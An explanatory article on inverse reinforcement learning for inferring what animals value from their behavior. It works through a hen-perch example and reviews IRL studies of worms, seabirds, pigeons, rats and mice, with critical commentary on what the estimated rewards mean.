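# Inferring what animals value from their behavior, and using it in AI objectives

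## What it means to infer a reward from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for estimating what an agent is pursuing from a record of its behavior. An IRL method returns a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action. The numbers are chosen so that an agent seeking a high total would behave roughly as the record shows. Engineers have used IRL mostly to train machines on human demonstrations. It also appeals to people who study animals, because animals cannot say what they want but a camera can record what they do all day. Neuroscientists and ethologists have applied IRL to worms, birds, rodents and monkeys, and a few writers have proposed that AI systems use it to learn animals' interests.

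The name comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The programmer supplies the reward, and the program finds the behavior that earns it. IRL reverses this by starting with the behavior and inferring the reward. Both use the same vocabulary, which a simple example of a hen going to roost can introduce.

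### A hen at dusk

A laying hen is in a pen with a litter-covered floor and a perch, and the lights are dimming. Her *state* is her situation at a given moment, such as "on the floor, lights going down". Her *actions* are the things she can do in that state, such as jumping up, walking on or settling where she is. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. A jump usually lands her on the perch, but sometimes another hen is in the way and she ends up back on the litter.

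The *reward function* assigns a number to each state and action, say 2 for settling on the perch and 0 for settling on the floor. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 is worth 1.8 if it comes one step later and about 1.2 if it comes five steps later. A *policy* gives the probability that she takes each action in each state. The *value function* V gives the total discounted reward she can expect from each state onwards, which is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the present step. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states she was in and actions she took during one recorded evening.

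Together, these elements form a Markov decision process, which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe as by far the most popular model of the observed agent. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If a rival chased the hen off the perch last night, and this affects what she does tonight, the description of tonight's state has to include the chase, or the model can't account for its effect.

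Hens care about perches. Olsson and Keeling (2002), in *The Push-Door for Measuring Motivation in Hens*, gave seven hens a weighted door to push open at lights-off. Six pushed through to reach a perch, and only one pushed through to reach a sham perch that a solid board made useless for roosting. The median hen pushed a weight for the perch that was 75 percent of the heaviest she had pushed for food when hungry.

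The choice of states matters even here. Brendler, Kipper and Schrader (2014), in *Vigilance and roosting behaviour of laying hens on different perch heights*, found that hens clearly preferred a perch to the floor only when the perch was higher than about 90 cm, and showed no preference at 80 cm or below. Olsson and Keeling's hens, of the same commercial strain, had worked for perches at 23 and 43 cm. A model with a single "on the perch" state could not reconcile the two experiments. One that also included perch height, company and the hen's upbringing might fit both, but would require estimating many more numbers.

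### The inverse problem

Stuart Russell raised the idea of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng gave it its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The analyst knows the states, actions, dynamics and discount factor, along with either the agent's full policy or a finite set of its trajectories, and must find a reward function for which the observed behavior is optimal. Ng and Russell gave three algorithms, two for a known policy and one for the more realistic case of having only trajectories.

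Russell's 1998 proposal, as Arora and Doshi recount, already mentioned computational models of human and animal behavior, which are hard to specify by hand. The 2000 paper gave two motives, both quoted by Rawat and Rust (2026) in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The first was the use of reinforcement learning and related methods as "potential models for human and animal learning". Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and songbird vocalization as examples. The second was to obtain a reward for training an artificial agent. Rawat and Rust describe a later engineering application, a Google Maps project that estimated travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

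The usual reason to infer a reward instead of copying the policy is that a reward should remain useful when the environment changes. Suppose the hen's policy is "at dusk, walk left and jump". If someone moves the perch to the right-hand wall, that policy is useless, but a reward of 2 for the perch and 0 for the floor should still predict where she will sleep. However, Ng and Russell recognized that many different rewards can make the same behavior optimal (reward ambiguity), and some of those rewards would predict behavior poorly in a changed environment.

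### From choice frequencies to a number

Suppose a hen chooses the perch over the bare floor in 88 of 100 trials, and nothing about the pen changes between trials. If either place carried even slightly more reward, a strictly optimal hen would choose it every time. So if we assume the hen is strictly optimal, the only rewards that fit her choices are those that make the two places exactly equal, which is implausible when she chose the perch so often.

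IRL methods therefore commonly assume soft-optimal choice: the hen takes better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. For a single choice with nothing to follow, the value of an option is just its reward, so

P(perch) = exp(r(perch)) / [exp(r(perch)) + exp(r(floor))].

The corresponding formula for the floor has the same denominator. Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms leaves

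r(perch) − r(floor) = ln(P(perch) / P(floor)) = ln(88/12) ≈ 2.0.

This is a small but complete example of IRL. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) describes such one-step choices as the special case in which states and dynamics are trivial. An even split would have given a difference of 0, and 99 perch nights would have given 4.6. If the hen had taken the perch every night, the estimated difference would have been infinite, which in practice means that the record is too short to set an upper limit. The sampling error is also considerable, since even if the 100 trials are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is about 1.4 to 2.6.

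The 2.0 has no absolute unit. A fuller version of the rule multiplies every reward by a consistency parameter β. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that raising β from zero to infinity takes the agent from choosing at random to always picking the best option. The calculation above used β = 1. With β = 2, the same 88 trials give a reward difference of 1.0. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) shows that, in general, choices identify only the product of β and the scale of the rewards. So if one hen scores 2.0 and her neighbor 1.0, the neighbor may want the perch less, or she may want it just as much and choose more erratically. A weighted door helps somewhat, because it measures how hard a hen will work to reach the perch and compares that with how hard the same hen will work for food.

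*LESS is More* (2020) traces the exponential to the psychologist Luce's choice axiom, which says that the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. Economists reached the same formula in a different way, and it entered IRL in the late 2000s. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, needed a probabilistic method because their records of real driving were noisy and imperfect.

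Under Luce's axiom, adding a copy of an option changes the prediction. If a second, identical perch is put next to the first, the odds of each perch against the floor stay at 88 to 12. The formula therefore predicts that the hen will sleep on a perch 94 times in 100 instead of 88, although nothing about her has changed. *LESS is More* calls this the duplicates problem. It is not unusual in a barn, where there may be many meters of near-identical perch.

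Researchers disagree somewhat about how to interpret the 12 nights the hen spent on the floor. Rawat and Rust set out the economists' reading, in which the agent always takes the option that is best at that moment, and its choices look random only because the observer doesn't record everything that influences them. Perhaps the perch was drafty on those 12 nights, or a hen she avoids was sitting on it. Some early work in IRL instead treated such choices as errors. For a one-step choice, the math is nearly the same under both readings, and we can't tell from the frequencies alone which is right. The difference matters to someone who cares about the hen, because she got what she wanted on all 100 nights under the first reading but missed it on 12 under the second.

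### When a choice has later consequences

Most of what animals do matters for what they can do next. A rat that turns left in a maze gets nothing for the turn itself. For such cases the analyst replaces the immediate reward of an action with its long-run value, written Q:

Q(state, action) = r(state, action) + γ × (expected V of the next state).

The hen's choice probabilities are now proportional to exp(Q), so the logarithm of the odds gives a difference in Q rather than a difference in reward. To recover the reward, the analyst must subtract the discounted value of what comes next from Q, but that value depends on later rewards, which are also unknown. Under soft-optimal choice with β = 1, the soft Bellman equation gives this value as V = ln(sum of exp(Q) over the available actions).

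Adding a second tier to the pen illustrates this. The hen can settle on the floor or hop to a low tier, where she can settle or climb to a high one. We assume that settling on the floor has a reward of 0, the hops carry no reward, the evening ends once she settles, and γ is 0.9 per hop. We also assume that she leaves the floor in 88 of 100 trials and, once on the low tier, climbs to the high one four times out of five.

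The calculation runs backwards from the last choice.

1. On the low tier the odds of climbing are 4 to 1. If settling on the low tier has reward L and settling on the high tier has reward H, then γH − L = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.
2. The value of standing on the low tier is therefore V = ln(exp(L) + 4 exp(L)) = L + ln 5 ≈ L + 1.61.
3. On the floor the odds of hopping up are 88 to 12, so γV = ln(88/12) ≈ 1.99, and V ≈ 2.21.
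4. Hence L ≈ 0.6, and H ≈ 2.2.

A one-step reading of the same 88 hops would have given the low tier a reward of 2.0, more than three times too high, because it attributes the high tier's appeal to the low tier.

The answer depends on the discount factor and the dynamics, which the hen's choices did not supply. With γ = 0.5 instead of 0.9, the same record gives about 2.4 for the low tier and 7.5 for the high one. Rawat and Rust note that analysts often fix the discount factor in advance. To see the effect of the dynamics, suppose that half of the hen's attempts to climb fail because the high tier is full, and that she then settles on the low tier. Leaving discounting aside, each attempt now gains her, on average, only half the difference in reward between the tiers, so the 4-to-1 odds of trying imply a difference of 2.8 instead of 1.4.

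This kind of crowding is common. *Commercial laying hens exhibit long-term consistent individual differences and behavioural syndromes* reports that in commercial aviaries, an average of 69.4 percent of the hens spent the night on the highest tier, 16.2 percent on the lower tier and 0.3 percent on the littered floor. The highest tier could not hold all the hens. With those percentages, the one-step formula gives the highest tier a reward about 1.5 higher than the lower tier. But some of the hens on the lower tier may have found no room above, and a record of where they slept does not show which ones had tried.

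For large problems, a standard method has a computer start from a guessed reward function, solve the soft Bellman equation, predict the animal's behavior, and compare the prediction with the trajectories. In the one-step case, a guess of 0 for the perch predicts 50 perch nights. The hen spent 88 nights there, so the computer raises the number until the prediction matches, at 2.0. Solving for V takes the most computation. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025), which models the behavior of mice, recovers rewards by the same subtraction of discounted future value, but shows the results only for experiments with discrete states and actions because V is intractable in other settings.

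### Reward, preference and welfare

A preference is a ranking of options, such as the perch over the floor. A reward function is a set of numbers inside a model, and it yields a ranking only once the analyst has added dynamics and a discount factor. Welfare is how well the hen's life goes for her, which the calculation doesn't measure. Olsson and Keeling connect motivation to welfare by adding the premise that good welfare requires letting animals perform the behaviors they are motivated to perform.

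An AI developer might still want the estimate, because a system that runs a barn needs an objective, and a reward function that covers what matters to a hen is hard to write by hand.

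## Estimating one fixed reward from the movements of worms, birds and rats

The hen had only two or three places to settle, and her choice frequencies were illustrative, whereas a camera or GPS logger tracking a real animal produces a long list of positions. To estimate a reward from those positions, researchers first have to decide what counts as a state, how the animal would move if it weren't pursuing anything, and which features of the world the reward may depend on. Researchers working with worms, seabirds, pigeons and rats have made these decisions quite differently, but all started by assuming that one unchanging reward function lay behind each set of recordings.

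### Worms on a temperature gradient

The most detailed example is a study of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimeter long. Worms that have been kept at a constant temperature with plenty of food will head for that temperature when put on a surface that is warmer at one end. Worms that went hungry at that temperature move away from it. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) tried to recover the strategies behind both behaviors. They worked in five phases: running the experiment, choosing the states, modeling uncontrolled movement, turning the recordings into sequences of states, and estimating the reward.

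The experimenters kept worms at 20°C, then placed 80 to 150 of them at the center of a 14 by 10 cm agar plate for 60 minutes. The temperature changed by about 0.45°C per centimeter across the plate. The experimenters used three gradients, 14–20°C, 17–23°C and 20–26°C, so that worms starting in the middle had to move somewhere warmer, stay put or move somewhere cooler to reach 20°C. Fed worms gathered around 20°C on all three.

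The model defines a worm's state by two things the worm can sense, the temperature T and its rate of change dT. It doesn't use position on the plate, the obvious choice, because a worm has no map of the plate. The model includes dT because earlier work had shown that temperature-sensing neurons called AFD respond to it. A worm at 18°C and warming is therefore in a different state from one at 18°C and cooling, while two worms several centimeters apart can be in the same state.

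The third phase needed a description of the passive dynamics, which are how T and dT would change if the worm exercised no control. The authors assumed that a worm mostly keeps going the way it was going. Its next temperature is normally distributed around T plus the change expected at the current rate, and its next rate of change is normally distributed around the current one. The authors say the math would also work with another distribution.

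In the fourth phase, software tracked individual worms at about 13.5 frames a second. From each worm's path, the researchers calculated the temperature it experienced at each moment and how fast that temperature was changing.

### Putting a cost on steering

For the estimation itself, Yamaguchi and colleagues used a linearly solvable Markov decision process, a type of model that Todorov introduced in 2006. It has no separate list of actions. The animal sets the probabilities of its next state directly, and pays for every departure from the passive dynamics. Its net reward at each step is

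r(s) − KL[π(·|s) ‖ P(·|s)],

where r(s) is the reward for being in state s, π is the animal's policy and P is the passive dynamics. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, under π, of ln(π/P), and it is zero when the animal simply drifts. The policy that collects the most net reward in the long run is

π(s′|s) = P(s′|s) exp(v(s′)) / Σ P(y|s) exp(v(y)),

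where the sum runs over all possible next states y. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so π is proportional to P(s′|s) exp(v(s′)). The animal goes where it would have drifted anyway, except that it favors states with a high value v.

Suppose that a worm at 18°C would drift to a warmer or a cooler state with equal probability, and that the warmer state has a value of 1 and the cooler one a value of 0. Under the formula, the worm moves to the warmer state 73 percent of the time, at a control cost of 0.11. Estimating value reverses this calculation. If tracked worms in that state move to the warmer one 73 times in 100, the difference in value is ln(73/27), or about 1. But if worms in the passive dynamics drift warmer 60 percent of the time, the same record gives a difference of only 0.6, and if they drift warmer 73 percent of the time, the difference is zero. The estimated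 value measures how far the worms' behavior departs from a baseline that the experimenters specified.

The exponential also means something different here. For the hen, it represented mistakes or unrecorded influences. The worm in this model makes no mistakes, and its movements vary because the penalty for controlling them completely would outweigh the gain.

The name "linearly solvable" comes from a change of variable. If z(s) = exp(v(s)), which the authors call desirability, then

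z(s) = exp(r(s)) × Σ P(s′|s) z(s′).

This equation is linear in z, so a computer can solve it without searching for the best action in every state. It has no discount factor either. For the inverse problem, the analyst can fit v directly to the observed transitions and get the reward afterwards by subtraction:

r(s) = v(s) − ln Σ P(s′|s) exp(v(s′)).

In the example, the second term is ln(0.5e + 0.5), or about 0.62. If the worm's present state also has a value of 0.62, that state's reward is zero, and all of its value comes from the states that can follow it.

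To fit v, the authors divided the T–dT plane into a grid and looked for the values that made the recorded transitions most probable. Some cells had little data, so they subtracted a penalty, λ Σ |v(s) − v(s′)|², for differences between neighboring cells, reasoning that animals behave similarly in similar states. On simulated worms, whose true value function they knew, the penalty cut the squared error of the estimated strategy by 88.1 percent. But it would also make a sharp aversion beginning at exactly 24°C look gradual. To set λ and the amount of noise in the passive dynamics, they split the recordings into nine parts, fitted the model to eight and kept the settings that best predicted the ninth.

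### Fed worms, starved worms and worms without certain neurons

For fed worms, desirability was highest at a steady 20°C, and the map had two bands. A diagonal band showed that warming was desirable below 20°C and cooling above it. A horizontal band showed that a steady temperature was desirable even away from 20°C, which matches an older observation that worms on a circular gradient crawl in circles. The paper calls the first pattern directed migration and the second isothermal migration.

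Directed migration resembles what engineers call proportional-derivative control, in which the correction depends on both the distance from the target and the speed of approach. Worms could also have reached 20°C by heading for it regardless of how fast the temperature was changing, or by switching abruptly between seeking warming and seeking cooling, as in an earlier computer model. The method did add information here, because counting the worms near 20°C can't distinguish these strategies.

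The map for starved worms had the horizontal band but no diagonal band, and desirability was lower at 20°C than at the temperatures around it. Yamaguchi and colleagues hypothesize that worms learn directed migration by associating a temperature with food, and that isothermal migration may be innate.

They also studied three strains, each genetically altered to destroy one type of neuron. Worms without the chemical-sensing ASI neurons or the temperature-sensing AWC neurons behaved normally, and their maps looked like those of ordinary fed worms. Worms without AFD neurons moved toward the cold. The desirability estimated for them rose steadily as the temperature fell and did not depend on dT, as one would expect if AFD neurons supply information about dT.

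The authors checked the fed-worm result in four ways.

1. They refitted the model with temperature as the only state. It predicted held-out transitions significantly worse than the model with both T and dT (p = 0.0002).
2. They simulated worms starting at 15, 20 and 25°C, using the estimated values. Most of them ended up around 20°C.
3. They made 1,000 shuffled versions of the temperature records and ran the whole estimation on them. Both bands were stronger in the real data (p < 0.001 for each). The shuffled records kept the original autocorrelation, so a band that arose merely because temperature changes gradually along a worm's path should have appeared in them too.
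4. They repeated the analysis on the worms without ASI neurons and found the same two bands.

Only the first check tests the model on behavior it was not fitted to. It shows that one model predicts better than another, but not how much of the worms' movement either predicts. The held-out data also came from the same set of experiments. Fitting the model on two gradients and predicting the third would have been a harder test. The model also leaves out part of the behavior. Worms alternate between long, gently curving runs and sharp turns, and the authors found no relationship between desirability and the rate of sharp turns.

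### What a worm's "preference" for 20°C amounts to

The authors write that the reward function "primarily represents the worms' preference", while desirability represents the strategy that results from weighing rewards against control costs. Value and desirability contain the same information, since one is the exponential of the other. A worm at 17°C and warming may be in a highly desirable state because it is heading to 20°C, even if being at 17°C carries no reward.

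That distinction is sound, but the authors don't keep to it. They discuss their results almost entirely in terms of desirability, then conclude that it identifies the states that are "pleasant and unpleasant" for the worm. By their own definition, desirability is not preference, and the calculation doesn't measure pleasure. A simple heat-seeking device with two sensors and a proportional-derivative controller could produce much the same map. The algorithm also returns a map for any record, including the shuffled ones.

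The inferred reward also depends on what the state includes. Fed worms probably steer toward 20°C because that is where the food used to be, but the state doesn't include food, so the model can only attach the reward to temperature. If food were included, the model might assign most of the reward to eating, and 20°C might be valuable only because food is likely there. This is the same mistake as crediting the hen's low perch with the appeal of the high one, except that here the model leaves out the later goal.

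Starved worms avoid the temperature that fed worms seek, which supports this reading. So "this worm prefers 20°C" seems to mean that a worm with this feeding history moves toward 20°C more than it would by inertia alone. A keeper who acted on the map by holding the plate at 20°C would give fed worms a temperature that signals food, but not the food itself.

### Filling gaps in seabird tracks

Hirakawa and colleagues (2018) applied IRL to shearwaters, which are seabirds, to fill in the missing parts of GPS tracks. Ogawa, Tamaki and colleagues (2019) describe that method in *Improved Activity Forecasting for Generating Trajectories* and compare it with their own faster version. A state is a map cell and a time step, and an action is a move to one of the eight neighboring cells. The reward is a weighted sum of landscape features that the experimenters choose and define for each cell. The computer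 finds the weights with the maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues, which assumes that a track's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Hirakawa and colleagues included time because seabirds often take indirect routes, whereas IRL on a map without time tends to produce direct ones.

Both teams fitted their models to 43 tracks and tested them on 10 others. They measured error as roughly the average distance from a point on one track to the nearest point on the other. Drawing a straight line across each gap gave an error of 12.2, an IRL model on a plain map gave 5.8, and the version with time gave 5.3. IRL more than halved the error, but a straight line is a weak baseline. Adding time reduced the error by only 0.5, which is small compared with the standard deviation of nearly 3 across the test tracks. It also increased the time for each update of the weights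 from 15 seconds to more than six hours.

The test used unseen tracks, but it was easy in one important respect, because the bird's positions before and after each gap were already known. The result shows that the estimated reward helps to draw a plausible route between two known points, but it is much weaker evidence about where a bird would choose to go.

Ogawa and colleagues also noticed that their grid made the model favor diagonal steps, because a diagonal step covers more ground than a straight one but the reward depended only on the cell. They corrected this by dividing the reward by the length of the step. The preference for diagonals was easy to recognize as an artifact, but a similar one in the weight for water depth or distance from the coast would be much harder to spot.

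Researchers read such weights as preferences. According to Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Hirakawa and colleagues used such weights to identify the environmental features that shearwaters prefer and to show that males and females prefer different routes. Takemura, Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Trajectories Prediction of the Black-Tailed Gull Using the Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go further and describe their reward map as an index of how much a gull "likes or dislikes" an area. In fieldwork from 2010 to 2018, they taped GPS loggers to wild gulls breeding on Kabushima Island in Japan. They divided the surroundings into 12 land-use types and made four feature maps for each, one marking where the type occurs and three based on distance to it.

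The gulls appeared to favor "sea" and "other land". The second category includes ports, artificial land and athletic stadiums, and the authors call the lack of finer categories their biggest problem. These gulls also eat food waste at fishers' markets, so a high weight on a category that includes ports may have more to do with the food than with the land. And because the colony is next to a city, a gull flying to a paddy field to catch insects may have to cross buildings even if it doesn't favor them. The authors show one predicted track beside the real one but report no overall error, so it is hard to say how well the 48 weights predict the gulls' movements.

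### Pigeons in a flock

A pigeon in a flock responds to other moving birds, so its reward has to depend on them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bird Flocking Behavior*, Pinsler, Maag and colleagues (2018) gave each pigeon its own reward function and estimated these functions one at a time. They used GPS positions recorded every 0.2 seconds from flocks of up to ten homing pigeons. They assumed that each bird sets its acceleration, which then determines its speed and position.

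They chose the reward features by hand: staying close to the others, not crowding them, heading the same way, not flying at the back, not flying on the right, and not accelerating hard. The features for the back and the right came from Nagy and colleagues' earlier analysis of the same recordings, which found that leaders tend to fly at the front and to the left. The acceleration penalty serves the same purpose as the steering penalty for the worms, but it has a simpler form, and the method estimates its weight.

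To test the method, they fitted the reward of one pigeon to 30 seconds of a homing flight and used it to predict the next 30 seconds. With separate features for every other bird and for the flock's average, the error doubled from 0.14 on the fitted stretch to 0.29 on the new one. With features for the flock's average and overall crowding, but none for individual birds, it was 0.39 on both. The set that included position at the front and on the left had the lowest error on the new stretch, 0.27, up from 0.23 on the fitted one. The paper gives no unit for these errors and no simpler model to compare them with, but the pattern is common in statistics. A richer set of features fits the old data more closely and loses more accuracy on new data.

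The researchers then tried to infer which birds follow which, assuming that if bird B has a large weight in bird A's reward, A is probably following B. Some sets of features produced circular hierarchies, and no hierarchy stayed consistent across several flights. Nagy and colleagues had found a consistent hierarchy in these recordings by measuring how quickly each bird copied another's turns. This suggests that the weights do not reliably capture how one pigeon influences another, even when the simulated birds flock convincingly. The researchers doubt that real pigeons respond to the flock's average, although features using it were enough to produce flocking.

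Islam (2026), in *Learning swarm behaviour from a flock of homing pigeons*, avoids the problem by fixing the hierarchy in advance, using the one from Nagy and colleagues. Each follower tracks one leader's path with a delay of 0.2 or 0.6 seconds. It is assumed to minimize a weighted sum of squared tracking errors and squared accelerations, and only the weights are unknown. Control engineers call estimating them inverse optimal control, which is much the same problem as IRL. The method may be adequate for designing drone swarms, which is the paper's aim. It provides limited evidence about pigeons, because it would fit weights for following a leader smoothly even to a pigeon that wanted something else.

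*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement* (2020) applies the type of decision process used in the worm study to groups of animals. It notes that few applied examples of IRL for collective movement exist.

### Predicting movement in a new place

A model can predict an animal's movements without a reward function. *Improving prediction region accuracy in marine animal movement with temporal fusion transformer* (2025) describes a neural network trained on the tracks of 434 southern elephant seals to forecast their locations and fill gaps within seven-day windows. Its location errors were 15 percent lower than those of the statistical models it was compared with. But its performance fell by about 30 percent on most measures in regions missing from the training data.

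An inferred reward should transfer better to new surroundings, as in the example of the hen whose perch was moved to another wall. Pinsler and colleagues came closest to testing this. They applied a reward estimated from a homing flight to a free flight around the pigeons' loft and reported that it produced sensible behavior, which they showed in a plot without giving a numerical error. Neither the worm study nor the seabird comparison reports a test in a new kind of environment.

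### Rats before and after training

In 2014, Sezener, Uchibe and Doya applied IRL to rats moving freely in a square arena, although Yamaguchi and colleagues later believed that theirs was the first study to identify a freely behaving animal's strategy with IRL. According to Ke and colleagues, Sezener, Uchibe and Doya mapped the rats' reward functions and showed how they changed from before training to after.

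As with the fed and starved worms, the reward in the rat maps is fixed within each estimate but differs between conditions, so the researchers need a separate estimate for each condition. Ke and colleagues criticize the rat, worm, pigeon and shearwater studies for assuming that a single reward function governs everything an animal does. Splitting the data is a reasonable remedy when the experimenter knows where to split it, as with worms starved before the test or rats trained between sessions. It helps less when a rat becomes thirsty halfway through a recording, because the list of positions doesn't show when its reward changed.

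## Estimating rewards that change with thirst, fatigue and past choices

If an animal's thirst changes during a recording, a single reward function has to account for its behavior both before and after the change. Suppose a mouse repeatedly reaches a junction with water on the left and its home cage on the right. It turns left 90% of the time before drinking and right 90% of the time afterward. If the record contains equal numbers of turns from before and after drinking, the log-odds formula from the hen example gives a difference in value of zero, so the mouse seems to have no preference. Fitting the two periods separately gives a difference of 2.2 in favor of water before drinking and 2.2 in favor of home afterward.

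Position tracking doesn't measure thirst, fatigue or curiosity, so the analyst can't add them directly to the state. Since 2022, several teams working with mice have instead treated the animal's current goal as a hidden variable, and estimated both the goal and the rewards from the animal's movements.

This gives the model a lot of freedom. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that when rewards can vary over time, reward ambiguity can arise at every time step. The analyst has to restrict how the reward may change, for example by assuming that it changes rarely. The methods for mice differ mainly in which restriction they impose.

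### The mouse labyrinth

The teams all tested their methods on the same recordings, from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The labyrinth is a branching tree of corridors with 127 nodes (63 T-junctions and 64 dead ends), and its entrance connects to the home cage. Two groups of ten mice moved through it freely in the dark for seven hours. One group had been deprived of water and could drink at a port in one of the dead ends, while the other had not been deprived and had no access to the port.

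A mouse in the labyrinth makes about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the animals made correct 10-bit choices, like picking one option from about a thousand, after only ten rewards. Many improved abruptly from one minute to the next.

For IRL, each node in the labyrinth is a state and each turn is an action. The labyrinth is a good test because the experimenters know one thing the thirsty mice wanted, water, and can check whether a method finds it. The mice's behavior is also hard to model with a fixed reward. The port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had no reason to stay. A fixed reward high enough to draw the mouse to the port will also tend to keep it there.

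### Goal maps with drifting weights

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, replaced the fixed reward with a weighted sum of what they call goal maps. A goal map assigns a number to every node and never changes. Only the weights on the maps change, so the reward for being at node s at time t is

r(s, t) = α₁(t) u₁(s) + α₂(t) u₂(s) + …,

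where u₁ and u₂ are the maps and α₁ and α₂ their weights. If u₁ is high only at the port and u₂ only at the entrance, a mouse that goes in to drink and comes out again has a falling α₁ and a rising α₂.

The weights follow a random walk, in which each weight equals its previous value plus a small random step. The steps are small because thirst, hunger and fatigue are assumed to change slowly compared with individual decisions. The maps also reduce the number of unknowns. A separate reward for each of 127 nodes at each of 20 time steps would require 2,540 numbers, while two maps and their weights require 294.

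The estimation alternates between the maps and the weights.

1. The computer fills both with random numbers.
2. It calculates the reward at each time step and solves the soft Bellman equation for the policy that this reward implies.
3. Holding the weights fixed, it adjusts the maps to make the recorded moves more probable, with a penalty for large numbers.
4. Holding the maps fixed, it adjusts the weights in the same way, with a penalty for sudden jumps.
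5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the estimates settle.

Ashwood and colleagues first simulated an agent on a small grid with known "home" and "water" maps, and accurately recovered both maps and their weights. Doubling a map and halving its weight leaves the reward unchanged, so they had to correct for arbitrary choices such as scale before comparing the recovered maps and weights with the true ones.

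In step 2, the policy at each moment is the one that would be best if the present reward lasted forever. The modeled mouse never plans for a change in its own goals, so expecting to rest later can't lead it to drink now. Later goal-switching methods share this assumption because they solve for a separate policy under each goal.

For the labyrinth, the team used a clustering algorithm to select similar trajectories, 200 from the thirsty mice and 207 from the others. The selection also excluded roughly the first 25 trajectories of each animal, made while it was still learning. The team fitted the model to 80 percent of the selected trajectories and tested it on the rest.

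For the thirsty mice, the method recovered a water map, with a large reward at the port and small ones elsewhere, and a home map, with a large reward at the entrance. The weight on the water map was high when a mouse entered and then fell, while the weight on the home map rose. For the other group, the method again recovered a home map, along with a map labeled "explore", which was positive at many nodes, strongly negative at the entrance and highest at a node near the entrance. In this group, the water port's node had about the same reward as the average node, as expected, because these mice couldn't drink there.

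On the held-out trajectories, dynamic IRL predicted both groups' moves much better than two IRL methods with a fixed reward: the maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues, and a version of it that uses a neural network.

The paper attributes the change in the thirsty mice to satiation and fatigue, but the timing makes fatigue an unlikely explanation. Home became more rewarding than water after about six seconds. The port is at least six moves from the entrance and each time step lasts one second, so a fast mouse would take roughly six seconds to get there. The weights may only reflect that the mouse had arrived, drunk and turned round. Because all the selected trajectories share one time course, each starting when a mouse enters, the method also can't show how thirst changed over the seven hours.

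### Goals that switch

A mouse heading for water may want it until it has drunk and then abruptly want something else, rather than wanting water gradually less with each step. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the animal has exactly one goal, or "intention", at any moment, and that each goal has its own reward function. In this model, the probability of switching depends only on the current goal, so a mouse that has been seeking water for a minute is as likely to switch goals at the next step as one that has just begun.

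The analyst doesn't know which goal was active at each moment, so the computer estimates the probability of each goal and revises it. Suppose the current estimate is a 70 percent chance that the mouse is seeking water and a 30 percent chance that it is heading home. The mouse then turns toward home, which a water-seeking mouse does one time in ten and a home-seeking mouse nine times in ten. Multiplying each goal's probability by the chance of that turn gives 0.07 for water and 0.27 for home, so the probability that the mouse was heading home rises to 79 percent. The full method also uses the moves before and after. Once every move has such probabilities, the computer refits each goal's reward, giving more weight to the moves that probably belong to that goal, then repeats the process with the new rewards.

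Zhu and colleagues used the same 200 and 207 trajectories and predicted held-out moves better than dynamic IRL for both groups of mice. They found two goals in each group, which they named "thirsty" and "tired" for the water-deprived mice and "exploring" and "tired" for the other group. They conclude that a step function describes changes in the mice's goals better than a smooth curve.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate that difference, because Zhu and colleagues' method also estimates rewards differently, by solving a set of linear equations. In a simulation where the agent switched abruptly between two goals, their method beat dynamic IRL even when both methods were limited to a single goal, with no switching to model. Zhu and colleagues credit this to how they estimate rewards. That may also explain some of the method's advantage with real mice.

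Changing the estimation method also changes the estimated rewards. The new method replaces the soft Bellman equation with a rule that sets the value of the next state to the value of its best action, so the modeled mouse makes noisy choices now but plans as though it will choose perfectly from the next step on. For the hen with two tiers, this rule would give the low tier a reward of about 0.8 instead of 0.6 for the same choices.

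### Adding location and memory

A mouse is more likely to stop seeking water at the water port than anywhere else, which a switching rule based only on the current goal can't express. In SWIRL (switching IRL), Ke and colleagues therefore let the probability of switching goals depend on where the mouse is. They also let the reward for a node depend on where the mouse was one step earlier. With these changes, they no longer had to select similar trajectories. They cut the thirsty mice's recordings into 238 stretches of 500 steps each, compared with about 20 steps in the earlier studies.

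They tested the two changes separately. Letting the location affect the switches improved the prediction of held-out moves, and so did letting the previous node affect the reward. The full version, with both changes, did best. The simplest version corresponds to Zhu and colleagues' model, although the team fitted it with their own software.

SWIRL recovered water, home and explore reward maps for the thirsty mice. The stretches it labeled water-seeking usually ended with a visit to the port, and those it labeled home-seeking usually ended at or near the entrance. Simpler versions switched goals more often and labeled some stretches water-seeking that included no visit to the port. Letting the reward depend on the previous node also captured some of the effect of the 90-second rule. In explore mode, the estimated reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 1.0 for leaving the port but only 0.4 for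 staying.

Giving the model two or three previous nodes instead of one improved prediction further, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 127 nodes, there are 127 × 127 = 16,129 combinations of the current node and just one previous node.

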